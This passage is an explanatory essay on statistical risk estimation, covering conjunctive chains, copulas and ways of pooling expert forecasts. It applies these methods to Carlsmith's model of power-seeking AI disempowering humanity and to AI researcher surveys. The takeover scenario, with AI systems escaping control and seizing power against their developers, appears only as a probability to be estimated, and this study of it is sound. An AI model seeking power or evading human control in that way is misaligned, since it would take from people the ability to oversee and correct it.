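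The single loop also gives wrong answers over longer periods. If the average is unknown but stays the same for ten years, the chance of at least one $1 billion attack is 11%. An analyst who treats the years as independent, with a 2.8% chance in each, gets 25%. This is too high because the simulation mixes different averages within the decade instead of keeping one throughout.

A worse mistake is to draw a new average for each attack, because the high and low draws within a year then largely cancel out. The expert's answers imply a 5% chance that 100 attacks cost more than $2 billion in total, but this simulation puts that chance well below 1%. It also raises the median total from $100 million to roughly $470 million. Expected damage stays at $525 million, so checking the mean would not reveal the error.

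### Six steps that must all happen

Estimates of catastrophe risk often multiply probabilities instead of dollar amounts. Suppose a catastrophe requires six steps, and the analyst thinks each step's probability, given the earlier steps, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1. The average probability for each step is 0.6.

For any two uncertain quantities x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E stands for the mean and cov, the covariance, measures how far the two rise and fall together. If the steps are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product is the product of the means. For six steps that is 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. The spread around each 0.6 doesn't matter.

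The assumed distribution greatly affects the median. A typical draw has three steps at 0.2 and three at 1, so the median is 0.2³, or 0.8%. A low value cuts a step to a third of its average, while a high value raises it by only two thirds, so the two don't cancel out when multiplied. Only 7 of the 64 possible combinations give a result above the mean, and those seven account for about three quarters of the mean.

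The analyst can check which of the two figures is the probability of catastrophe by adding an inner loop that simulates each chain, with every step happening or failing at random according to its drawn probability. Catastrophe occurs in 4.7% of all the simulated histories, so 4.7% is the probability of catastrophe. The 0.8% is the median across the draws, meaning that half the draws give a higher probability of catastrophe and half give a lower one.

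Now reverse the structure. Suppose there are six alternative routes to catastrophe, any one of which is enough, and each has a probability of either 0 or 0.8. To avoid catastrophe, every route has to fail, and each fails with probability 1 or 0.2. The arithmetic is the same as before, but it now applies to survival. The mean probability of catastrophe is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, and the median is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Widening the spread in stages moves the two medians in opposite directions:

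| Probability of each step | Mean, six steps | Median, six steps | Probability of each route | Mean, six routes | Median, six routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 0.4 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.5 or 0.7 | 4.7% | 4.3% | 0.3 or 0.5 | 95.3% | 95.7% |
| 0.4 or 0.8 | 4.7% | 3.3% | 0.2 or 0.6 | 95.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.2 or 1 | 4.7% | 0.8% | 0 or 0.8 | 95.3% | 99.2% |

Added uncertainty therefore lowers the median risk estimate in a conjunctive model, where several things must all go wrong, and raises it in a disjunctive model, where any one of several things is enough. Neither shift is evidence about the actual risk, because the analyst has only become less sure of the inputs.

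### Carlsmith's chain

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) presents the best-documented conjunctive model of AI catastrophe. It estimates the probability that AI systems seeking power against their developers' intentions will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. Carlsmith gives each of six steps a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened, and multiplies the probabilities to get about 5%. He calls the numbers "subjective, unstable" and would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps.

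In the 2022 essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also published under the pseudonym Froolow, Bates argued that Carlsmith and others had left out something important by multiplying single numbers. Bates wrote it for a contest in which the Future Fund, a philanthropic body, offered prizes for arguments that would change its estimates. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if advanced AI is invented, and gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its direction.

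Bates adapted Carlsmith's chain to the fund's question by assuming that advanced AI is invented and adding a step to exclude cases where people deliberately order an AI system to do catastrophic things. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk answered the survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Average of Bates's respondents |
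|---|---|---|
| Building the relevant AI systems becomes feasible | 65% | Assumed |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 97.2% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately orders the catastrophe | Not included | 62.5% |
| The systems meet conditions in which they can do great damage | 65% | 85.1% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is disempowered | 40% | 57.0% |
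| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87.2% |
| Product | 5% | 18.7% |

When Bates asked the respondents directly for the overall risk, the average was 23.2%, fairly close to the product.

The simulation then used individual answers instead of averages. In each of 5,000 runs, it picked an answer to each of the six questions separately at random and multiplied the six. Around half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or higher. Bates reported a headline figure of 1.6%, the geometric mean of odds of the 5,000 results, which is calculated by averaging the logarithms of their odds and converting the average back to a probability.

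The method came from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations when plausible estimates suggest there should be many. They showed that the puzzle largely goes away once the estimates include realistic uncertainty. Bates expected AI risk to "dissolve" in the same way, since it is also a product of very uncertain factors. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

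### Which average answers the question

Several readers replied that the headline figure came from the choice of summary statistic. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results was 9.65%. The fund's 3% mark lies between the two figures, so the fund would have much more reason to change direction if it accepted one than if it accepted the other.

For the probability of a catastrophe, the critics have the better argument, and the arithmetic mean is the right average to use. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a patient gets a drug with a 0.1% chance of a serious side effect or one with a 40% chance. The patient's overall chance is the arithmetic mean, about 20%. The geometric mean of odds gives 2.5%, and an insurer who set premiums by it would lose money. The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for pooling forecasters' opinions of the same event, and Bates weakly preferred it for that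 reason. But each result in the simulation represents a possible world, weighted by how likely that world is, and only the arithmetic mean of such results is consistent with the rules of probability.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's model, explains why the method works for the Fermi paradox but misleads here. The Fermi paradox concerns the probability that the number of other civilisations is below one. That probability lies at the lower end of the distribution, and uncertainty increases it. The question about AI concerns the mean. When the modellers started from Carlsmith's six numbers and steadily increased the uncertainty around each, the median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean fell only slightly. The mean fell at all only because they held the median of each input constant. When they held the mean of each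 input constant instead, the mean of the result did not change.

Bates's distribution can still be useful. If half of the plausible worlds have a risk below 3% and a few have a risk above 50%, finding out which kind we are in could be very valuable, and Bates recommended that funders spend more on doing so. In the survey, the step about containing a dangerous system seemed the most informative, which a single figure of 9.65% could not have shown. But the low median or geometric mean does not mean that the risk is smaller than people thought.

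The critics' other main objection was to the model's structure. A purely conjunctive model multiplies the probabilities of all the steps, so one low answer makes the result low, however high the others are. People also lower the product each time they avoid giving a probability near 100% or forget to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. The model also omits any route to catastrophe outside the chain.

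*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* gives an example of the opposite structure. Some researchers think that catastrophe will follow unless people solve several problems first. If there are six such problems and all must be solved, success is the conjunction, and adding uncertainty raises the median risk. The effect reverses only if the modeller believes something different about what catastrophe requires. Rewording Carlsmith's steps as negatives does not reverse it, because a 99.2% median chance of avoiding catastrophe in the six-step example is the same claim as a 0.8% median risk.

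Bates tested the structure in a limited way by merging some steps that might be inseparable. This made very low results less common but hardly changed the geometric mean of odds. The chain was still conjunctive after the merging, so the test doesn't address the objection. Bates acknowledged that structural uncertainty needed to be treated separately.

### What separate resampling removed

The simulation's arithmetic mean, 9.65%, is still only about half of the 18.7% that Bates got by multiplying averages. By the covariance formula, adding independent uncertainty can't change the mean of a product, so the gap must have another cause. It may be the separate resampling. People who gave a high answer to one question tended to give high answers to others, and the simulation broke those links by taking each answer from a different person.

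Six calculations from the same survey show that this explanation is wrong for the fall from 18.7% to 9.65%, although separate resampling did have a large effect of its own:

| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds for each question, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Arithmetic mean for each question, then multiply | 9.74% |
| Resample each question separately, arithmetic mean of the results | 9.65% |
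| Resample each question separately, geometric mean of odds of the results | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, arithmetic mean of the results | 17.3% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, geometric mean of odds of the results | 2.3% |

The 18.7% was calculated from geometric means of odds. When most answers are high and a few are low, this average is well above the arithmetic mean. For answers of 20%, 90% and 99%, for example, the arithmetic mean is 70% and the geometric mean of odds is 86%. Over six questions, these gaps multiply. Using arithmetic means from the start gives 9.74%, almost exactly the simulated mean, without a simulation. Missing answers and random error can account for the small remaining difference. The estimate therefore fell from 18.7% to 9.65% because the two calculations used different kinds of average.

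Comparing arithmetic means isolates the effect of separate resampling. The mean is 17.3% when each person's answers stay together and 9.65% when they are resampled separately. Bates accepted that assuming independence might roughly halve the result, but didn't consider this a fatal flaw when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

The six-step example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose there are only two respondents, one who gives every step a probability of 0.2 and one who gives every step a probability of 1. The first respondent's overall estimate is close to zero and the second's is 100%, so the mean is 50%. Resampling each step separately gives a mean of 4.7%, because most of the results combine confidence about some steps with doubt about others, a view neither respondent holds.

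Separate resampling also lets outliers affect more of the results. A respondent with extremely low answers to three questions affects 1 in 42 results when the answers stay together, but about 3 in 42 when the simulation draws them separately. At one reader's suggestion, Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, and the geometric mean of odds rose from 1.6% to roughly 7%.

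The interactive model has a similar problem. Its makers took estimates from reviewers of Carlsmith's report, fitted a distribution to the answers for each step, and sampled the steps independently. The reviewers' median estimate was 9.15%, yet half of the simulated distribution lies below 1%. Independent sampling probably explains much of this gap. The modellers note that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, but their model includes no covariance.

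An easy remedy is to keep each person's answers together, as one published set of cyber risk models does by sampling one expert at a time. This isn't necessarily right, because some of the links between a person's answers may reflect general optimism or pessimism and have little to do with AI. The links between different people's answers also differ from the links in one person's beliefs. For example, an expert who gives only single numbers may still think that all six steps depend on the same unknown fact.

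### When the inputs share a cause

A single fact can easily affect several inputs. If making AI systems safe is very hard, developers are more likely to build unsafe ones, and those systems are more likely to escape control. In the cyberattack model, better security could lower both the number of attackers and their success rate. Dependence can also be negative, for example if expensive attacks prompt companies to strengthen their defences, which reduces the number of later attacks.

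In the six-step example, suppose there are two equally likely kinds of world. In a "hard" world, each step has an 80% chance of having the high probability, 1, and a 20% chance of having the low one, 0.2. In an "easy" world, these chances are reversed. Each step is still equally likely to be 0.2 or 1 overall, so an analyst who looked at the steps one by one would see no difference from the independent case. But the mean of the product is now 0.84⁶, or 35%, in the hard world and 0.36⁶, or 0.2%, in the easy world. The overall mean is 17.7%, nearly four times the figure for independent steps, even though the correlation between any two steps is only 0.36.

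If the six steps are either all high or all low in each draw, the mean is 50%. The mean is lowest when exactly three of the six steps are low in every draw, which makes the product 0.8% every time.

| Relation between the inputs | Mean, six steps that must all happen | Mean, six alternative routes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly three of the six are low every time | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Independent | 4.7% | 95.3% |
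| Shared cause, correlation of 0.36 | 17.7% | 82.3% |
| All high or all low together | 50% | 50% |

Each individual distribution is the same in all four rows. Adding spread did not change the mean of the chain, but dependence can multiply it by more than ten. Positive dependence raises the risk when several things must all go wrong, and lowers it when any one of several is enough. So layers of protection that all fail for the same reason are worth much less than the same number of independent layers. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, also criticises "linear" models of AI catastrophe and argues that the structural relationships between a model's layers make the probability of doom higher than it might first seem.

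### Copulas and Fréchet bounds

To simulate dependent inputs, the analyst needs a rule that links them without altering their individual distributions. A copula does this. It is a joint distribution for the random numbers u that the simulation feeds into the quantile functions. If F and G are the cumulative distributions of two inputs, meaning the probabilities of falling at or below x and y, their joint distribution is

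H(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y))

where C is the copula. Under independence, C is simply F(x) × G(y).

The Gaussian copula is the simplest to use. The analyst draws two standard normal numbers with a chosen correlation ρ, converts each to a u between 0 and 1 with the normal cumulative distribution, and continues with the second step of the Monte Carlo procedure. In the running example, with both the number of attacks and average damage lognormal, this gives:

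| Correlation between the logarithms | Expected annual damage |
|---|---|
| −1 | $156 million |
| −0.5 | $286 million |
| 0 | $525 million |
| 0.5 | $965 million |
| 1 | $1.77 billion |

The median is $80 million in every row. A correlation of −0.05, which few experts could distinguish from zero, would bring expected damage below the regulator's $500 million threshold. When an estimate is this close to a threshold, assuming independence can determine whether it falls above or below, as can the choice of distribution family.

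A correlation doesn't fully describe dependence either. With a Gaussian copula and ρ at 0.5, if one input is above its 99th percentile, the other has about a 13% chance of being above its own. At the 99.9th percentile the chance is about 5%, and it falls towards zero at higher percentiles. With a Student-t copula with four degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the chance levels off at about 25%. The two copulas behave much alike in the middle of the distribution, but the second produces many more draws in which both inputs are extreme. An analyst estimating catastrophic risk therefore has to choose the copula's tail behaviour as well as the tails of the individual distributions, and has even less evidence for that choice.

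If nothing is known about dependence, the analyst can calculate how far it could matter. The Fréchet bounds give the limits for any two quantities:

max(F(x) + G(y) − 1, 0) ≤ H(x, y) ≤ min(F(x), G(y))

When two events each have a 60% probability, the chance that both happen is 36% if they are independent, but it can be anywhere from 20% to 60% depending on how they are related. This range applies when the 60% figures are overall probabilities. A chain such as Carlsmith's instead uses conditional probabilities, which already specify how each step depends on the earlier ones.

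The upper limit on the mean of a product of two positive quantities comes from using the same u for both, and the lower limit from using u for one and 1 − u for the other. In the running example, the lower limit is $156 million (the top row of the table) and the upper limit is $1.77 billion (the bottom row). With more than two quantities, the upper limit works the same way, but the lower limit is harder to find because three quantities can't each move opposite to the other two.

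The bounds are usually wide, and the extreme cases are often implausible, but the bounds are still a quick test. If the whole range lies on one side of the threshold, the analyst can stop worrying about dependence. If it doesn't, as here, the next step is to ask the expert about it.

### Asking experts about dependence

Few people can give a sensible answer to "What is the correlation?", so the questions should be about things the expert can imagine finding out. One option is a conditional probability: "Suppose you learned that the number of attacks was above your median of 80. How likely is it that average damage is above your median of $1 million?" An answer of 50% indicates independence. For a Gaussian copula, an answer of q converts into a correlation:

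ρ = sin(π × (q − ½))

An answer of 60% gives a correlation of 0.31 and expected damage of $765 million, while an answer of two thirds gives 0.5 and $965 million. As with a fitted curve, the analyst should show the expert what the answer implies. With a correlation of 0.5, learning that there were 240 attacks would raise the expert's median for average damage from $1 million to about $4.5 million. An expert who finds that absurd should reconsider their original answer.

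It may be easier to ask the expert about causes than about correlations. The expert names something that would make several inputs high together, such as the release of a much more capable AI model, and gives its probability. The expert then estimates each input twice, once with that cause and once without it. The analyst simulates the two cases separately and weights the results by the probability of each case. This takes more of the expert's time, but it produces reasons that other people can check, which a correlation alone doesn't.

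In a chain of steps, the wording of the conditional question matters most. Suppose an expert believes that the probabilities of six steps are either all high or all low, and that the two cases are equally likely. The first step has a 60% chance of happening. If it happens, that is evidence for the high case, so the expert should give the second step 87%, the third 97%, and the rest more than 99%. The product is 50%, which is correct. An expert who answers 60% each time has assumed that the earlier steps happened but hasn't treated this as evidence about the later ones, and the product falls to 4.7%. Analysts should therefore word the question so that the expert imagines looking back from a world where the earlier steps have happened, and explains why they did before giving a number for the next one.

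## Combining experts who disagree

The running example has used one expert so far, but most studies ask several people the same question and get widely different answers. The analyst then needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several probabilities or curves into one. Experts rarely choose this rule or the distribution family. In a large survey of AI researchers, the pooling rule and the wording of the questions affected the result far more than the family did.

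### Pooling single probabilities

The simplest rule is to average the experts' probabilities. For whole distributions, this gives the mixture, or linear pool. If Fᵢ(x) is expert i's probability that the quantity is at most x, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, then

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₙFₙ(x)

A mixture suits an analyst who thinks one of the experts has the right distribution but doesn't know which. Each expert's weight is then the probability that their distribution is the right one.

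For the geometric mean of odds with equal weights, the formula is

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where o = p ÷ (1 − p)

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares the two rules on the pairs (1%, 10%) and (0.1%, 10%). Two more extreme pairs continue the pattern:

| Experts' answers | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
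| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% and 10% | 5.005% | 0.33% |
| 0% and 10% | 5% | 0% |

When the lower answer drops tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about two thirds. Adamczewski finds this sensitivity appealing in theory but advises using the geometric mean only if extreme answers should be taken at face value. An expert who says 0.1% may have strong evidence or may be overconfident, and readers can't tell which from the number alone.

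Another advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same result whether the analyst pools before or after the experts update on the same evidence. Suppose both experts in the first pair learn a fact that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Each should double their odds, which also doubles the pooled odds. With the arithmetic mean, updating first gives 10.1% and pooling first gives 10.4%. This argument concerns the opinions of different people, so it doesn't justify applying the rule to simulated results, as *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* does.

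A third option is the median. If three experts say 0.1%, 1% and 10%, the median is 1%, and it stays at 1% if the highest answer rises to 90%. This protects the estimate from a careless answer but removes the influence of a well-informed minority. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A regulator with a 10% threshold would reach opposite conclusions depending on whether it used the median or the mean.

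### Answers of 0% and 100%

Taken literally, an answer of 0% means that no evidence could make the expert consider the event possible. Few experts who answer 0% can mean that, and many are probably rounding to a whole percentage.

A single answer of 0% or 100% overrides all the others in a geometric mean of odds, but not in an arithmetic mean. If 99 respondents say 10% and one says 0%, the geometric mean gives a pooled probability of zero. A single 100% makes it 100%, and if both appear, the result is undefined. These answers are common. In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 0% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within ten years, and more than a quarter of those asked about retail salespeople were 100% sure that machines would be able to do that job by 2073.

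The analyst can winsorise the answers, which means replacing extreme ones with a less extreme limit, but the result then depends heavily on the limit. If half of the respondents say 0% and half say 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% with a limit of 1%, but only 0.33% with a limit of 0.01%. Adamczewski tried several limits on the survey data and found that the arithmetic mean roughly matched the geometric mean of odds when answers were limited to between 10% and 90%. He considers these limits extreme, since the survey asked some respondents for the years at which they would give 10% and 90%. He also rejects winsorising for a headline result because the choice of limit is so subjective.

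With a small panel, the analyst can go back to the expert and ask whether zero means less than one in a hundred, one in ten thousand or one in a million, but the format of the question may influence the answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, written by its lead researcher Katja Grace, describes a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which a group gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower when the researchers showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". Grace notes that she knows of only one observation of this effect, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally round it to 0% or 1% than to 5%. Her reply is reasonable for the survey's median, but it doesn't establish what experts who answered zero meant.

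### Averaging quantiles

For a quantity such as damage, the analyst can average the experts' values at each probability instead of their probabilities at each value:

Q(u) = (Q₁(u) + Q₂(u) + … + Qₙ(u)) ÷ n

Averaging the experts' lower bounds, best estimates and upper bounds separately, as in the IDEA protocol, is a form of quantile averaging. Since the mean of a distribution is the area under its quantile function Q(u), averaging quantiles gives the same expected harm as an equal-weight mixture, but almost every other property of the two combined distributions can differ.

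Suppose two experts are each confident about the average damage per attack but disagree with each other. One gives a 90% interval from $0.5 million to $2 million, with a median of $1 million. The other gives an interval from $50 million to $200 million, with a median of $100 million. A lognormal curve fits each of them exactly. With 100 attacks a year, the pooling rules give:

| Pooling rule | 90% interval for average damage ($m) | Chance that annual damage exceeds $2 billion | Expected annual damage |
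|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 0.58 to 172 | 50% | $5.5 billion |
| Average of quantiles | 25 to 101 | 98.6% | $5.5 billion |
| Average of the quantiles' logarithms | 5 to 20 | 5% | $1.1 billion |
| Geometric mean of odds at each value | 8 to 12.5 | 0.01% | $1.0 billion |

The mixture gives a 50% chance of exceeding $2 billion because one expert is nearly sure that damage will be higher and the other is nearly sure it will be lower. Averaging quantiles makes damage above $2 billion almost certain. Averaging logarithms puts 90% of the probability between $5 million and $20 million, though each expert gives that range less than one chance in ten thousand. The geometric mean of odds produces an even narrower interval, which makes a sharp disagreement look like near-certainty about a value that both experts reject.

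A milder disagreement can still move an estimate across a threshold. Suppose a second expert joins the running example and gives a 5th percentile of $1,000, a median of $100,000 and a 95th percentile of $10 million. With lognormal fits, expected annual damage is $525 million for the first expert and $504 million for the second. Mixing the two distributions or averaging their quantiles gives $514 million, but averaging the logarithms of the quantiles gives $456 million. That is below the regulator's $500 million threshold, although both experts' estimates are above it. The second expert's mean is high because their uncertainty is very wide, and averaging the logarithms narrows it.

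The evidence on averaging quantiles is mixed. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) found that averaged quantiles outperformed averaged probabilities in professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation. *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence* (Cooke, 2023) found the opposite in 49 expert panels whose members had answered test questions. The true answers were inconsistent with the averaged quantiles at the 5% significance level in 28 panels, compared with only two panels for equally weighted averages of the experts' probabilities.

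The difference is probably related to how much the experts disagree. Economic forecasters work from the same official statistics, and when their forecasts are similar, a mixture can be wider than necessary. A panel on AI-enabled attacks has much less shared data, so the mixture is the safer default unless there is evidence that the panelists' own intervals are wide enough.

### Weights from test questions

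All the rules so far can use equal weights, treating every expert as equally reliable. Cooke's classical model, which the statistician Roger Cooke developed for technical risk assessments, instead bases the weights on how experts answer test questions. The analyst knows the true answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. Each expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question, and the analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four ranges these points define.

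If an expert judges uncertainty well, the four ranges should contain about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Call these expected shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. With N questions, the calibration score is

calibration = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

where χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. The score is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For 20 questions, with the misses divided evenly between the two ends and the hits evenly around the median, it falls quickly:

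| True values inside the expert's 90% intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 12 of 20 | 0.006 |

The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for experts with narrower distributions. The analyst can also give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. The final weights add up to 1 and go into the mixture formula. Calibration scores usually vary much more than information scores, so one or two experts often receive most of the weight.

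Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and judge the result, which is an easy test to pass. In a harder test, they set the weights with 80% of the questions and judged the result on the rest. Performance weights then did better in 26 studies on a score that multiplies calibration by information.

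However, the performance-weighted distributions were less well calibrated than the equal-weight ones on the held-out questions, and scored better overall because they were much more informative. An analyst who worries more about understating a catastrophe than about reporting a wide range may not accept that trade-off. Cooke also invented the method, so independent replications would be valuable.

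Suitable test questions are hard to find for AI risk. A panel on cyberattacks could estimate figures from an incident report due out next month, such as total ransom payments or the number of firms affected. No such report exists for the first AI-caused catastrophe, and someone who predicts ransom payments well may be no better than other experts at judging whether an AI system will escape human control.

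Even questions about AI's past progress can be hard to mark. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded AI researchers' earlier forecasts for 32 milestones, such as translating as well as a fluent amateur, and found it "hard and subjective" to say exactly when AI had first achieved something. If marking requires judgement, an expert's weight depends partly on who marks the answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects. As those forecasts come due, the panel could accumulate test questions with clear answers, although they would still mostly test forecasts of ordinary change.

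### Gamma curves in the survey of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI provides a better-documented test of an analyst's choices. For the 2023 edition, the research group AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded. Their answers predate much of the recent progress in AI.

Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative probability curve for each milestone. Half gave the probability that the milestone would be reached within each of three fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The original analysis fitted a gamma distribution to each set of three points, then averaged the fitted probabilities for each year, which gives an equal-weight mixture of the respondents' distributions.

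The gamma has only two parameters, so it can't always fit all three points, and Adamczewski found that the fitting method made its misses worse. The method minimised the squared errors in the probabilities, which gives a gap between 90% and 95% the same weight as one between 50% and 55%. When a gamma curve couldn't fit all three points, it tended to fit two closely and the third poorly. In the poor fits he examined, the third was always the 10% or 90% point.

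In one case, a respondent gave a 90% chance that the milestone would be reached within 150 years, or odds of 9 to 1. The fitted curve gave odds of about 7,000 to 1, which is wrong by a factor of 777. Adamczewski recommends minimising the log loss instead:

log loss = −Σ [pᵢ ln(p̂ᵢ) + (1 − pᵢ) ln(1 − p̂ᵢ)]

where pᵢ is the respondent's probability and p̂ᵢ is the fitted one. This penalises a curve heavily for treating something the respondent doubted as almost certain. He also replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three points, and tried other conventional families such as the Weibull.

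The gamma curves misrepresented some respondents badly, but the average over all respondents barely moved when Adamczewski changed either the distribution family or the fitting method. He suggests this may be because most of the individual fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand it.

Part of the explanation may be that the survey's headline result is the year in which the pooled probability reaches 50%, and a curve that gives 99.9% instead of 90% at a distant date has little effect on that year. Expected damage in the running example depends far more on the tail, so the choice of distribution family mattered there. A poor fit alone doesn't show whether the family is driving a conclusion. To find out, an analyst has to change the family, keep everything else the same and see how much the figure that matters for the decision changes.

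### Pooling and wording

The wording of the questions had a much larger effect. The survey asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The survey team pointed out that an occupation can be seen as a complex task or a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. With the same gamma curves and the same pooling rule, they are 63 years apart:

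| Question | Distribution family | Pooling rule | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Gamma | Mixture | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations | Gamma | Mixture | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Flexible | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

These are Adamczewski's calculations. The survey team's own date for occupations was 2116.

The answers also depended on whether respondents gave years or probabilities. Among those who gave years for the task question, the median time to a 50% chance was 20 years. Among those who gave probabilities, the median was only 30% at 20 years and reached 50% at 40 years. Grace lists this kind of inconsistency among the survey's most serious limitations and says that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable".

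Adamczewski gets 2073 by combining both questions and taking the median of the respondents' probabilities for each year. This estimate differs from the 2047 one in the question, the pooling rule and the distribution family, so the gap between them doesn't measure the effect of the median alone. When he compared the two pooling rules on the same question, the median gave later dates than the mixture for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

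Pooling by the median therefore produces a steeper curve, which implies more certainty about the date. Suppose five experts are each certain of a different year: 2030, 2040, 2060, 2090 and 2300. The mixture gives a 20% chance by 2030, 60% by 2060 and 80% by 2090. The median is 0% until 2060 and 100% from then on, because three of the five experts are certain that the milestone will have been reached by 2060. This helps explain why Adamczewski's combined curve takes only 55 years to rise from 20% to 80%. The mixture takes 79 years for tasks and almost 800 for occupations, where a sizeable minority of respondents gave very low probabilities even for distant dates.

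Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median improves on the mixture. He chose it because it gives the same result whether the analyst pools probabilities or years. Other ways of pooling years fail on this survey. For instance, when respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated, a few gave enormous numbers, so the mean answer was 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

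The pooling rule doesn't always matter this much. When Atkinson fitted gamma curves to another set of forecasts of artificial general intelligence and pooled them by the geometric mean of odds, the results were "pretty similar" to the original ones. An analyst can test the effect of the pooling rule, like that of the distribution family, by changing it and keeping everything else the same.

Adamczewski is moderately confident that combining tasks and occupations is an improvement. He argues mainly that readers will remember one number anyway, and that publishing two lets them choose. He looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, and seven reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the earlier task date, and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that many readers never learn about the later occupation date.

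However, the two groups of respondents didn't answer quite the same question. Those given the task version had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while those given the occupation version first considered a series of specific jobs. A combined date can hide the most useful finding, that a change of wording moves the answer by decades. Publishing both separate dates next to the combined one would address most of this concern.

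### The answers from December 2024

AI Impacts published the next edition in September 2026, using answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports 50% dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, based on 1,580 respondents. Both dates are earlier than in 2023, but they are still 56 years apart.

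The article doesn't state the pooling rule. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his software, which can apply several pooling rules, for later editions. The five-year shift for tasks is evidence of a change in opinion only if the survey team analysed both editions the same way. The respondents had published in 2023 and probably underrepresented the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on.

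The risk answers are easier to compare because they need no fitted curves. The median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. When people favour round numbers, a small change in the answers can make the median jump. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If that share had been 49%, the median would have been below 10%, but the mean would hardly have changed.

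### Spread of opinion and sampling error

The survey's earlier charts showed a 95% confidence interval around the average curve. The survey team calculated it by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the existing respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the average each time. The interval measures how much the average might have differed if the team had surveyed another random sample of the same kind of researcher, not how much the researchers disagree.

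For the mean of n answers with standard deviation s, the 95% interval is approximately

mean ± 1.96 × s ÷ √n

If 500 researchers say that an event is certain and 500 say that it is impossible, the mean is 50% and the confidence interval runs from about 47% to 53%, even though none of them gave an answer near that range. Surveying 4,000 researchers who were divided in the same way would halve the width of the interval without reducing the disagreement.

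The actual survey partly shows this pattern. Adamczewski found that for 2080 and 2100, the probabilities of automating every occupation formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. When he combined tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents ranged from 1% to 60% for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103. He shades that middle half on his chart because a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole plot. The spread within the middle half reflects both disagreement between people and the effects of wording, since different respondents saw different questions.

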